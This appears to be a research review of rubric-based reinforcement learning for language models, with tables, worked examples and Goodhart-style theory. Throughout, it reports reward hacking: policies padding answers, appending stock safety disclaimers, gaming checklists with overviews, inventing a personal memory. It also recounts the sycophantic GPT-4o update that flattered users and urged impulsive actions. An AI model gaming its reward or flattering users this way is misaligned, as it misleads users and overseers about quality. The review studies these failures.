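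Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no panel. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable the same responses are for the policy without the rubric. They call this difference the self-internalization gap. It shrinks as the policy learns to write as if it had read the rubric, and in all four main runs it closely followed the panel's scores (correlations of .91 to .97). But the gap indicates only whether the policy is still learning the list, so if the list is incomplete, the gap can keep shrinking while the responses get worse.

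### Better with the rubric, worse without it

To look for gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues focused on the medical run with the stronger judge. They had the panel of three models compare responses to 500 prompts from before and after training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not.

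Both comparisons produced a winner by majority vote on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the panel preferred the trained model when judging with the rubric and the original model when judging without it. The reverse happened on 8.

In the comparison without a rubric, the panel also rated each response from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
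| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The training made the answers cover more of what the questions called for. But they also became much more bloated, strayed further from the question and contained more mistakes, and the panel thought these problems outweighed the gain.

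The results on HealthBench show that a rubric-based test can miss such a decline. The HealthBench score rose 45%, from .212 for the original model to .308 for the final checkpoint. On the same conversations, the panel's overall rating without a rubric fell from 4.64 to 4.41, and the panel preferred the original model on 57% of the prompts with a clear winner. The HealthBench gains that Gunjal and colleagues reported could hide a similar decline.

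The drop in overall quality is smaller on HealthBench than on the other medical prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues connect the weaker effects with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give more weight to avoiding faults. But those rubrics can't explain the ratings given without a rubric, because the model never trained on them and the judges who gave those ratings never saw them. Length is a likelier reason, since the trained model's responses were 1.7 times as long as the original model's on HealthBench and 2.8 times as long on the other medical prompts.

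### Rewards for including things

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the decline to what the criteria reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for the 500 prompts, about 26 per prompt. Presence-based criteria, which a response meets by containing something, accounted for 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require avoiding a fault accounted for 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group.

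| What the criterion requires | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Several items of a kind, such as symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A style or way of communicating | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Keeping something out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
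| No incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The largest improvement was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add with a stock sentence at the end of an answer. Topic mentions came next, since the response only has to raise a subject. Specific statements improved less, because the model has to know the fact.

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. Nine each require a particular fact, and the tenth is "contains no incorrect statements". A short, accurate answer with three of the facts scores 4/10. If the policy adds a few paragraphs with three more facts and one error, it loses the accuracy point but scores 6/10. Further errors don't lower the score, because the response has already failed that criterion. The condolence rubric has the same imbalance, with 7 of its 8 points for including something, but its remaining point is for staying under 80 words, which at least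 discourages longer responses.

The policy also receives only rewards during training, not the list of criteria for each prompt. With the medical rubric in its prompt, the original model earned .75 of the available reward by the panel's judgment, compared with .25 without the rubric. A policy without access to the criteria can improve its chances of meeting them by including anything that might plausibly be on the list. This would explain why completeness and padding increased together.

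Rubric writers could include a criterion for brevity, but they aren't always encouraged to. Gunjal and colleagues told the models that wrote their rubrics to add an item about conciseness "if brevity is valued" and to label it optional, which gives it the lowest weight in their scheme.

Mahmoud and colleagues have only correlational evidence for this account of the decline. They followed the same prompts through training and found that responses that met more of the presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of .53) and to contain more factual claims (.44) and more incorrect ones (.20). Meeting the other criteria had no such association with length. The proportion of claims that were wrong did not change with presence-based scores, so the longer answers contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. The additional errors can still harm a patient who acts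 on them, but they don't mean that training made the model less reliable on any particular point.

Retraining the policy with more weight on criteria about faults could test the explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues name this as a next step.

### How far to trust the judges without a rubric

The judges without a rubric still had instructions that listed the five qualities in the ratings table and described low, middling and high scores for each. Padding lowers the score for conciseness and often for relevance. The score for factual correctness depends on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two wrong claims and a 1 for five or more, so a longer answer with the same error rate gets a lower score. Under the instructions, a response that lists many items and gets several wrong should also score below a shorter, fully accurate one.

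The experiment shows that a detailed checklist of contents and a short list of general qualities can rank the same two responses in opposite orders. It doesn't show that readers would prefer the original model. They might well like the longer answers, since Findeis and colleagues found that a taste for "overly lengthy" responses helped predict choices on Chatbot Arena. But language models also tend to favour long responses, so Mahmoud and colleagues had reason to push their judges against length. Medical and science experts had checked the panel's verdicts on individual criteria, but not its overall preferences. Only a comparison by patients or physicians would settle whether the responses got worse for readers.

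The five qualities don't include tone or coherence, so the experiment gives evidence about padding, drift and accuracy, but not about whether rubric training makes an answer colder or more disjointed.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so another run might have come out differently. Overall quality did fall in all four main runs when GPT-5.4 alone rated the responses without a rubric, which makes a chance result somewhat less likely. The researchers also tried larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but only to study judge errors.

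| Run | Growth in response length | Change in overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini as judge | 4.1 times | −2.26 |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini as judge | 2.4 times | −1.65 |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 2.8 times | −0.95 |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B as judge | 1.6 times | −0.31 |

Both length and the judge affect quality here. The medical answers lengthened more with the stronger judge than the science answers did with the weaker one, but they lost less quality.

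### Experts who preferred the trained model

Human experts judged rubric training more favourably in a different field. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to write research plans. They used one language model to extract a research goal and a list of criteria from each of 6,872 machine learning papers, and another to select the ten best criteria. A frozen copy of the original model judged the plans.

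The judge gave a plan credit for a criterion only if the plan addressed it and the relevant part violated none of seven general guidelines. These ruled out vagueness, overlooked flaws and unnecessary complexity, among other things. Plans had grown much longer in early experiments, so Goel and colleagues set a limit of 750 words. A plan over the limit lost one point, the most it could earn from the whole rubric.

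They then recruited 25 experts to compare plans from the original and trained models for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each comparison. The experts stated their preferences before they read the rubric, and their instructions described both plans only as AI-generated.

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
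| Which better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is more thorough and rigorous? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to execute? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible and less complex? | 36.4% |

When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model 31 times and the original twice. The average overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. This is good evidence that rubric training can improve a response as a whole, as judged by people who haven't seen the list. The pattern resembles the medical results in that the plans covered more and became more complicated, but here the experts thought the extra coverage was worth the added complexity.

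The plans became less feasible even though cost and effort were among the seven guidelines. The training judge rated the plans as more efficient as training went on, but Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model applying the same guidelines, rated them as less efficient. A listed quality can therefore still deteriorate if the judge can't recognise it.

Goel and colleagues also found that training stopped helping after about 120 steps. The training judge's scores kept rising, but Claude's scores began to diverge from them, and the later plans contained superfluous details. They used the model from step 100 for the comparison with experts, so the favourable result applies to a model from before the damage they could detect.

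For medical research and for preprints from other sciences, they had no expert judges and used models instead. When given rubrics, three models judged that training had improved the plans in both fields. Without rubrics, the models disagreed. GPT-5 preferred the trained model's plans in 61% of the medical comparisons and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 69%, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred them in only 29%. On the machine learning goals, which experts had also judged, GPT-5 matched the expert majority 75% of the time, Gemini 74% and Claude 50%. The choice of judge could therefore reverse the conclusion about a trained model. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, by contrast, the three judges agreed with one another, each preferring the original model on 68% to 73% of prompts.

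### When tone is on the list

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) report that rubric training can make a model sound less like a machine. They assembled over 10,000 rubrics, written by people, language models or both, and trained another 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on about 5,000 prompts.

For creative and personal writing, their rubrics consist of a few broad dimensions that the judge scores from 1 to 5. One rubric, for a style they call plain narrative, is mainly about tone. It rewards short sentences, concrete details and understated emotion, and counts any trace of "AI-speak" as a serious failure.

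The trained model's score rose from 77.8 to 81.9 on a creative writing benchmark and from 73.4 to 79.6 on a test of emotional intelligence, both judged by a language model. Huang and colleagues also give examples of the change in tone, but their main one is not very convincing. Asked when it had felt most alive, the trained model described a solo trek in the Swiss Alps, with the line "My body was a symphony of ache". That line is ornate, though the rubric rewards restrained prose. The original model had replied that it doesn't have personal moments as people do, and offered to help the user explore the question. Its answer is duller, but it doesn't present an invented memory as its own. The criteria for plain narrative don't include honesty. One example proves little, and the user may have wanted a story, but an incomplete rubric would allow this kind of lapse in honesty.

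Huang and colleagues also have more systematic evidence that training on some qualities can harm others. A model trained only with rubrics for creativity and empathy did about 6 points worse on two tests of following exact instructions. One trained only with rubrics for following instructions did 2.2 points worse on the test of emotional intelligence. They call this a seesaw effect and reduced it by training first on instructions and then on creative tasks. Training had mixed effects on abilities further removed from the rubrics. The final model's general knowledge score hardly changed, and it did better on one mathematics competition but 4.3 points worse on a coding benchmark.

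*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes an outside comparison that supports both the gain and the decline. Huang and colleagues' model beat its original version on several open-ended tasks, especially Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole responses to difficult requests, but it did worse on two tests of following instructions. The comparison was a baseline for a competing training method, whose developers had some interest in finding weaknesses in Huang and colleagues' model.

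### Why the results differ

The biggest contrast is between the medical answers, which a panel thought were worse after training, and the research plans, which experts thought were better. But the two experiments differ in many ways.

| | Medical answers | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the policy | 7 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
| Source of the criteria | Reference responses | Published papers |
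| Criteria per prompt | About 26 | 10 |
| Checks for faults | 8.6% of the weight | On every criterion |
| Maximum length | 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) | 750 words |
| Training steps at evaluation | About 475 | 100 |
| Who compared whole responses | Three language models | Three experts per goal |

Language models wrote the criteria in both cases, so human authorship can't explain the difference. The source material may matter more. A published paper records what researchers found they needed to do, and the experts rated 84% of the criteria drawn from such papers as at least necessary for a good plan.

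The check for faults probably helped. Under Goel and colleagues' scheme, an extra paragraph on a required topic adds no reward if it is vague or needlessly complicated, at least when the judge notices. They also trained a smaller policy without the seven guidelines. Model judges preferred the full method's plans in 69% of comparisons, although the two policies were trained for different numbers of steps. The judges still found the full method's plans less feasible, so the check did not remove the tendency to add complexity.

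Rubric training doesn't always make responses longer. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a policy on 321 prompts with expert-curated criteria, about seven per prompt. The policy's average rubric score on 81 other prompts rose from .756 to .795, while its responses became 33% shorter. The prompts came from a test of following complex instructions, where extra text creates more opportunities to break one. This result suggests that the incentive to add material depends on the task and the criteria, though shorter responses aren't necessarily better.

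Mahmoud and colleagues trained for more than four times as many steps, at a learning rate about four times as high. But stopping early requires a signal that something is wrong. Goel and colleagues got that signal from a stronger judge, which used the same kind of rubric and can expose the training judge's mistakes. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the HealthBench score improved until step 350 and then held nearly steady, so a developer watching that score would have had no reason to stop sooner.

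The choice of evaluators may also explain part of the contrast. A researcher with 45 minutes to study a plan may welcome an additional control experiment and skip the steps that seem excessive. Someone with a medical question is less able to tell which paragraphs matter, and the panel had instructions to mark padding down. A clearer test would be to retrain the medical policy with a strict word limit, keep everything else the same, and have physicians and patients compare its answers with the original model's.

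## Is this a new Goodhart risk or the one preference models already had?

Rubric training made the medical answers more complete, but also less concise and less relevant. The reward doesn't depend on qualities missing from the list, but training can still damage them because they can compete with listed qualities for something limited, such as the words in a short note or the reader's attention.

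### A reward that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse this situation mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a designer values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but gives an AI agent a reward that depends on only some of them. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, so beyond some point the agent can't increase every attribute at once.

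Take a simple case with two attributes. Let $a$ stand for the useful facts in a medical answer and $b$ for how easy the answer is to read, and suppose that its true value is

$$V = \sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}, \qquad a + b \le 100$$

The square roots give both attributes diminishing returns. The rubric scores only $a$. Before training, $a$ and $b$ are both 30, which leaves 40 units unused.

| Stage | $a$ | $b$ | True value |
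|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 30 | 10.95 |
| All units in use | 70 | 30 | 13.84 |
| Later in training | 90 | 10 | 12.65 |
| End of training | 100 | 0 | 10.00 |
| Best possible | 50 | 50 | 14.14 |

At first, training can raise $a$ without changing $b$, and the reward and the true value rise together. Once $a$ reaches 70, every further unit of $a$ has to come from $b$. The reward keeps rising, but the true value falls, because a unit adds more to the true value when it goes to the attribute that has less.

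The value stays above its starting point until $b$ has dropped to about 1. So training could remove nearly all of the answer's readability before the model became worse overall than the original. A developer who compared only the original and final models might see a small improvement and not realise that a version from partway through training was much better.

In this example, the agent uses up the spare units first. The reward doesn't require this, and a wasteful agent could reduce $b$ from the start.

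### When the loss is large

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If any $b$ were left, the agent could trade some of it for more $a$ and earn a higher reward. They note that this isn't always bad. If the true value were $2a + b$, for example, giving up readability for facts would be worthwhile.

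Their main theorem gives two conditions under which the designer's loss can be as large as you like. The first is that pushing any attribute far enough in either direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state. Diminishing returns are the typical way to meet this condition. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the example, $b$ stops at 0, so the final value is 10 and the loss is modest. The loss could be much larger if $b$ could become negative, as when a condolence note goes from impersonal to insulting. Under these conditions, the result holds for any optimisation method.

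The theorem also assumes that the reward always increases with the listed attributes. A rubric of yes-or-no criteria violates this assumption, because its score stops rising once a response has met every criterion. If the criterion in the example were "$a$ is at least 60", the agent could meet it from the spare units, and the true value would be 13.22. But a threshold of 90 would force $b$ down to 10.

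This ceiling gives limited protection, because a policy that can't see the criteria still benefits from covering more than any one rubric requires. Group Relative Policy Optimization also divides the differences in reward by their spread within the group, as *Rubric Dropout* describes. The pressure therefore disappears only when every response in the group gets the same reward. If 15 of 16 responses get full marks and one misses a minor criterion, the adjustment is as strong as if that response had missed half the rubric.

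### Limiting the change or changing the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to require the agent to leave the omitted attributes unchanged. In the example, $b$ would stay at 30 and $a$ would stop at 70, for a value of 13.84. But it is hard to protect a large set of qualities that nobody has listed. Early attempts limit how much the agent changes the world as a whole. Developers do something similar when they penalise a policy for moving away from the original model, though this also limits the changes they want.

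The designer could instead update the reward along the way, each time choosing the attributes where one more unit would add the most value. With $a$ at 70 and $b$ at 30, that means rewarding $b$ until both reach 50, which gives the best possible value. Improvement is guaranteed only if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes slowly enough for the designer to keep up. If the agent might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

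Updating also requires somebody to notice that $b$ is falling. Noticing the fall is easier than foreseeing it, but a test built from the same rubric won't reveal it.

### Paying for what can be measured

Economists have studied this problem in employee pay. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider an employee who divides effort among several tasks, where working harder on one makes it harder to work on the others. If the employer can measure only one task and pays well for it, the employee puts more effort into that task and less into the rest. The employer may therefore do best to offer only a weak incentive for the measured task. A fixed wage can be the right choice even when the available measures are good and employees respond strongly to bonuses.

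Their best-known example is paying teachers based on pupils' test scores. Teachers might then spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. The argument for a fixed wage works because teachers do some of this encouraging without being paid specifically for it.

Similarly, a language model already writes coherent and mostly polite text before rubric training begins, so the rubric doesn't have to reward coherence to get it. But strong pressure on other qualities can reduce it. Short training then corresponds to a weak incentive, which fits the good results that Goel and colleagues got after 100 steps. The comparison isn't exact, since a policy doesn't tire as a worker does. Also, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, paying for one task can help another if the two complement each other. A criterion that requires clear reasoning, for example, might also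 make a response more coherent.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that rewards, like employment contracts, can't specify everything people want. Contracts leave things out because writing and enforcing every term would cost too much, or because the parties expect to renegotiate when they know more. Law and custom can fill the gaps in human contracts, though. The paper concludes that AI researchers should expect rewards not to fully match what people want. This applies to rewards from preference models as well as those from rubrics.

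### How preference models fail

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" preference model instead. They had it label pairs of responses, trained proxy preference models on those labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. The policies' gold scores rose at first and then fell, while their proxy scores kept improving. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the stage at which raising the proxy score strictly lowers the true one, and describes it as an extreme form of Goodhart's law.

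For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score's improvement with the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's responses have moved from those of the original model. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the preference model's size and training data. By this formula, the improvement peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

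The curve looks like the one in the worked example but has a different cause. These preference models were imperfect copies of the gold model, and optimisation produced responses that they scored too highly, even though nobody had left an attribute out of the models.

Overoptimisation also happens without a separate preference model. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues found that the formula describing overoptimisation of reward models also fits this kind of training. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

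Length is a problem in rubric training too. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), every policy trained on a rubric judge's scores loses up to half a point of reward for responses over 4,096 tokens. But a rubric can reward length even if nobody likes it, whereas a preference model may learn to value length from people's choices.

*Rubric Dropout* reports the same rise and fall for rubric rewards. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and tested it every 20 steps on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench. The share of test rubrics met kept rising according to the training judge, reaching 72%. According to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, it peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. Both judges used the same test rubrics, so the gap between their scores comes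 from judge error, not from anything the rubrics omit, and in this respect a rubric judge fails much as a preference model does.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Three days later, the company began withdrawing it because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

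OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to launch because of the positive user data. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let qualitative concerns block a launch even when the metrics look good.

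The testers had noticed a fault that no metric measured. Users' ratings did not reveal it either, because many users responded well to it in the moment. A reward learned from people's reactions can reflect qualities missing from any list, but it can also favor things that people would reject on reflection.

A written criterion might have helped. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and a rubric could have included that rule, provided that the judge could tell sycophancy from ordinary kindness. The episode is weaker evidence about preference models in particular, because OpenAI did not explain how it turned the ratings into a reward. It also suspected that other changes contributed, including how the model used its memory of past conversations.

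### Checklists against preference models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue for lists in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots and had models of various sizes respond to them. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then listed the ways a response could fail. Each became a yes-or-no question with an importance score from 0 to 100.

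The larger model scored pairs of responses from the policy on these questions, aided by short programs where exact checks were possible. Viswanathan and colleagues kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these pairs with direct preference optimization, using the response with the higher weighted score as the chosen one. For comparison, they repeated the method with two published preference models, Skywork and ArmoRM, selecting the pairs and the better responses.

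| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 36.2 |

Only the checklists improved the model on all five benchmarks. They did best on the first three, which test whether a response follows explicit instructions, much as a checklist does. But Skywork, the best preference model, did best on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, where another language model compares whole responses. Its lead on AlpacaEval is 8.6 points, or 4.4 after a correction for length. The paper's title is therefore too strong, since checklists were better for stated requirements but not for general quality as the language model judged it.

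The checklist itself seems to have mattered. When Viswanathan and colleagues had the same 72-billion-parameter judge rate responses without one, the trained model's score on InFoBench fell to 76.1, below its score before training.

In early experiments, though, the policy sometimes gamed the checklists by writing a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues countered this by adding one item, with the maximum weight, to every checklist. For this item, the judge assessed whether the response addressed the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and suited the context in tone and formality. Their successful checklists thus included a catch-all item that left relevance and tone to the judge.

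Direct preference optimization also puts less optimization pressure on a reward than reinforcement learning does. The policy learned from a fixed set of pairs, so it could not search for new responses that would mislead the judge. Viswanathan and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

### Telling excellent responses from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, think that overoptimisation comes mainly from errors in ranking the best responses. They consider training that rewards a policy but penalises it for moving away from the original model. If $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the original probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is

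$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ now stands for the strength of the penalty. The exponential makes the top of the scale far more important than the rest. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the probability of a response with a reward of 1 by about 148 times as much as that of a response with a reward of 0.5.

To see what errors cost, Zhang, Wang and colleagues assume that the true quality of the original model's responses is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The reward may put them in the wrong order, but its scores have the same even spread. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of a response with reward $u$, the average quality after training is

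$$\int_0^1 w(u)\, q(u)\, du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\, dv}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a correct reward raises the average quality from .50 to .90. The average still reaches .90 if the reward ranks the worse half of the responses in reverse order, but only .60 if it ranks the better half in reverse.

The theorem covers any reward, including a rubric's total, which is also a single score. Chen and colleagues nevertheless cite this work as evidence that single-score rewards fail where rubrics succeed. The theorem also doesn't describe omissions very well, because it assumes that the reward depends only on overall quality. Under that assumption, two equally good responses always get the same score, but a rubric that ignores tone could give a warm response fewer points than a thorough one, even if readers liked them equally.

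Rubrics can fail to separate the best responses, since several may meet the same criteria. In one medical example from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, two answers correctly diagnose a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both score 18 out of 20. The researchers showed GPT-4.1 the two answers and had it revise the rubric to distinguish them. The new version included a criterion for urgent imaging, which only one answer recommended, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

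They repeated this with the two highest-scoring responses from a pool written by 16 strong models. On pairs of good responses, the original rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40% of the time, counting ties as wrong. Four rounds of refinement with varied responses raised agreement to 48%. Even the refined rubrics were much less reliable on good responses than on weaker ones, where agreement was 70%.

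Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained policies on preference models, with the same reinforcement learning settings and medical prompts. The win rate in the next table is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's response to one from Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained version of the same model.

| Reward | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model, trained on the policy's own responses | 26.8% | .304 |
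| Preference model, trained also on a stronger model's responses | 30.7% | .303 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | .300 |
| Rubric refined with one pair of strong responses | 26.5% | .316 |
| Rubric refined with four varied pairs | 34.4% | .351 |

A simple rubric did worse than either of these preference models on whole-response comparisons and about the same on HealthBench. Only the more carefully refined rubrics did better on both evaluations. This suggests that the quality of the rubric matters more than the choice between a rubric and a preference model.

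The comparison also favours the refined rubrics in some ways. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and later judged the responses, though it also labelled the pairs used to train the preference models. HealthBench itself relies on rubrics, which may help them too. The preference models were trained on only about 5,000 pairs of each kind, whereas Zhang, Wang and colleagues mention successful preference models that used up to 20 million examples. Their point that a rubric needs less data is fair, particularly in medicine, where large preference datasets are hard to find.

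With longer training, policies trained on simple rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, both in win rate and on the benchmarks. Policies trained on refined rubrics also declined, but much later.

These experiments provide little evidence about tone. Only 0.5% of the changes to the medical rubrics concerned communication quality or tone. The researchers hand-picked one set of general prompts that each had an objectively better response, and they excluded creative writing, such as a request for a good bedtime story.

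### What is specific to lists

Preference models already had most of this risk. Any reward will leave something out or measure it badly, and a model optimised hard enough will exploit the flaw. Judge errors and overlong answers also occur with both kinds of reward. But under explicit aggregation with an accurate judge, a quality missing from the rubric has a weight of exactly zero, whereas a preference model usually gives some weight to whatever influenced people's choices, even if the amount is wrong.

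A small weight can make a large difference. Suppose a preference model in the worked example gives readability a fifth of its proper weight. Suppose also that some preference models reward flattery, $c$, which draws on the same 100 units but has no true value. Full optimisation then gives these results.

| Reward | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{a}$ | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.00 |
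| $\sqrt{a} + 0.2\sqrt{b}$ | 96 | 4 | 0 | 11.77 |
| $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b} + \sqrt{c}$ | 33 | 33 | 33 | 11.55 |
| $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b} + 2\sqrt{c}$ | 17 | 17 | 67 | 8.16 |

Giving readability even a fifth of its proper weight keeps the final value above 10.95, its level before training. But a preference model that overvalues flattery can do more damage than a rubric that omits readability. Which reward is safer therefore depends on how large these errors are, and the example doesn't show that.

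A quality that a rubric doesn't list can still get some weight through halo effects or implicit aggregation. A preference model, on the other hand, can't learn to reward a quality that hardly varied in its training pairs.

Lists also let a policy earn reward one criterion at a time, as with the safety disclaimers in the medical answers. Many rubrics repeat general criteria such as "well-organized". *Rubric Dropout* gives the example of a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which would earn credit for organization on every prompt regardless of content. A preference model can have such loopholes too, but it scores the whole response, so it can at least learn that an addition made a response worse.

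No published experiment seems to have compared rubrics and preference models under equal optimisation. Viswanathan and colleagues kept the training method the same but used only fixed pairs of responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning for both, but only in medicine, and they left the preference models out of their longer runs. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test a preference model, so the reversal they found when judges worked without the rubric can't show whether a preference model would have done less harm.

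A fair test would compare the rubric and preference-model rewards at equal distances from the original model, plotting quality against distance as Gao and colleagues did. Comparing them after the same number of training steps would not be enough, since one reward may change the policy faster than the other. People would have to judge the whole responses, because scoring them against criteria would favour the rubric, and scoring them with a preference model would favour the preference-model reward.

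## Can a better rubric recover what was left out?

Researchers have tried to repair rubrics by adding criteria, rewriting them, combining them differently and varying which ones count. The best test of a repair is whether people prefer the resulting responses as a whole. None of the main results below comes from asking people, so the closest substitute is a language model that compares whole responses without seeing any criteria. A stronger judge that applies a rubric can reveal the training judge's errors but not what the rubric omits.

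### Finding new criteria during training

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) start with human-written rubrics and add criteria during training to catch faults that nobody foresaw.

At each step, the current policy writes eight responses to a prompt. A control model, either the original model or the policy from the previous step, writes eight more. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the responses in eight pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. About eight new criteria remain after duplicates are merged. The judge scores the policy's responses on the old and new criteria together, and the training algorithm updates the policy. When the same prompt comes up again, the search for new criteria starts over.

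In one example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric's criterion is that the response mentions limewater turning milky. Two answers earn full marks. One adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. Neither addition affects the score until somebody compares the answers and writes a criterion about it.

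Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts. Another language model compared whole responses without a rubric to produce the results in the next table. The middle column gives AlpacaEval results corrected for length.

| What the policy trained on | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Overall rating, no rubric | 42.2% | 26.9% | 51.0% |
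| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| The same, with criteria from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| The same, with criteria from pairs (original model as control) | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| The same, with criteria from pairs (previous policy as control) | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

The new online criteria raise the AlpacaEval win rate by up to 8.6 points over the human rubrics, or by 2.4 to 3.5 points after correcting for response length. The same correction eliminates the human rubrics' 16-point lead over the untrained model, which suggests that the lead came mostly from longer responses. The remaining gain from the online criteria is modest, but the judges who measured it saw no rubric.

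Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for adding criteria. Let $g_U$ be the direction in which the true reward would change the policy, $g_R$ the direction in which the rubric changes it, and $w_I$ the weights of the missing criteria. Then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\cdot\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

The square root depends only on the policy, so the largest possible error is proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. But the argument assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, so it covers only wishes that somebody could have listed and leaves out any quality that depends on how the parts of a response fit together.

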